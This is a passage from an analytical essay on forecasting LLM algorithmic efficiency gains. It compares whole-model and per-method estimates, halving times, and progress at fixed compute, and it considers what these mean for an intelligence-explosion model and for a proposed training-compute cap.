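The GPT-3 forecast covers about four years, so the last column of the table applies to it directly. The recalculated median was a 215-fold reduction in compute, with an 80% interval of 40 to 1,200. This falls between the 53 implied by the loss-based study and the 1,300 from the 2025 benchmark study. That position makes sense, because the forecast includes better data but leaves out distillation and most training after the main run.

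The agreement still only weakly supports the forecast. Epoch AI's interval of 2- to 50-fold a year becomes 16- to 6-million-fold over four years, so a forecast of 20 or 100,000 would have passed the same check. Suppose a forecaster averages the logarithms of the forecast's median, 215, and Epoch AI's, 10,000, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The whole-model estimate gets a weight of only 6.5%, and the median rises from 215 to about 276. Even that adjustment assumes that the two estimates measure the same thing.

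A large gap between the two estimates is more informative, as long as both use the same years, starting model and measure of ability. If the product of the separate multipliers is far below the whole-model estimate, the list may omit important methods, or the forecaster may have applied too large a discount to gains that grow with scale. If the product is far above it, the methods may overlap or fail in large models, or developers may not have adopted them.

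Gundlach and colleagues' current total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but this gap needs no explanation. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, a total of 3,360 corresponds to a halving time of about 11 months, well inside the 2024 study's interval of 5 to 14 months.

Estimates that agree closely can be just as misleading, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published rates with similar halving times. The 8-month figure comes from the 2024 study of training compute. The 7.5-month figure is for the falling cost of running models, which the post attributes mainly to distillation. The 6-month figure comes from Dario Amodei's guess that progress is fourfold a year, which may include better use of hardware.

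The post also describes how a rate like Amodei's could lead to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and goes from running them at 60% of their theoretical speed to 40%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%, and could fairly claim a 1.5-fold improvement. But a forecaster who multiplies that improvement by the growth in chips overstates the total, because the improvement only reversed the earlier drop.

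### Progress when compute stays fixed

Whole-model estimates cover a period when compute budgets were growing quickly, so we can't simply apply them to a future in which compute stays fixed. Forethought illustrates this with the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with historical growth in compute, but about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer.

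Both doubling times are probably too short. Forethought spreads the gains over 2017 to 2025, but Gundlach spreads the 155-fold fixed-compute gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives a doubling time of 18 months. The ratio between the two rates is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the period, as long as both totals use the same one. The logarithm of 155 is about half the logarithm of 21,400, so holding compute fixed roughly halves the rate of progress.

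A correction of that size could change the conclusion about whether AI research can become self-sustaining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. This requires AI systems to be able to do a growing share of research tasks and to do more research per unit of compute. Efficiency gains sustain the explosion only if the return to research effort is above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency.

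Tadepalli estimates this return at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress contributes more uncertainty than any other input, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

Halving the rate of efficiency progress would lower the return to 0.54, well short of what an explosion requires. But it isn't clear that the full correction applies. Tadepalli's model concerns the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out limits on the compute for training and experiments.

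Scale dependence also makes past trends less reliable for forecasting, and Forethought argues that this could raise a forecast as well as lower it. If some methods help only above a certain compute budget, each increase in compute makes new ones worth finding. Researchers with compute fixed at 10^32 FLOP might discover many improvements that would have been useless at 10^27 FLOP. Because measured trends support slower progress, while the argument for faster progress is mostly about methods that might exist, a reasonable forecaster would lower the median forecast for progress at fixed compute but keep a long upper tail.

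Epoch AI also noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year even though training compute had grown little. It considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods.

The proposed cap would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and its drafters assume that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would after three years match a run of 2.7×10^25 FLOP at the starting efficiency. If progress is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would match one of only 5.2×10^24 FLOP. Catch-up estimates become relevant if developers can still distil larger models from before the cap, because they could then approach those models' abilities much sooner. A regulator would therefore also need to control access to the older models.

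Forethought gives AI 2040 as an example of a plan that lets compute grow while holding back algorithms. Under that plan, training runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. If a method's multiplier followed a trend like the Transformer's, it would rise from 1.5 at 10^26 FLOP to about 72 at 10^32, a gain that would be noticeable even with a clumsy implementation.
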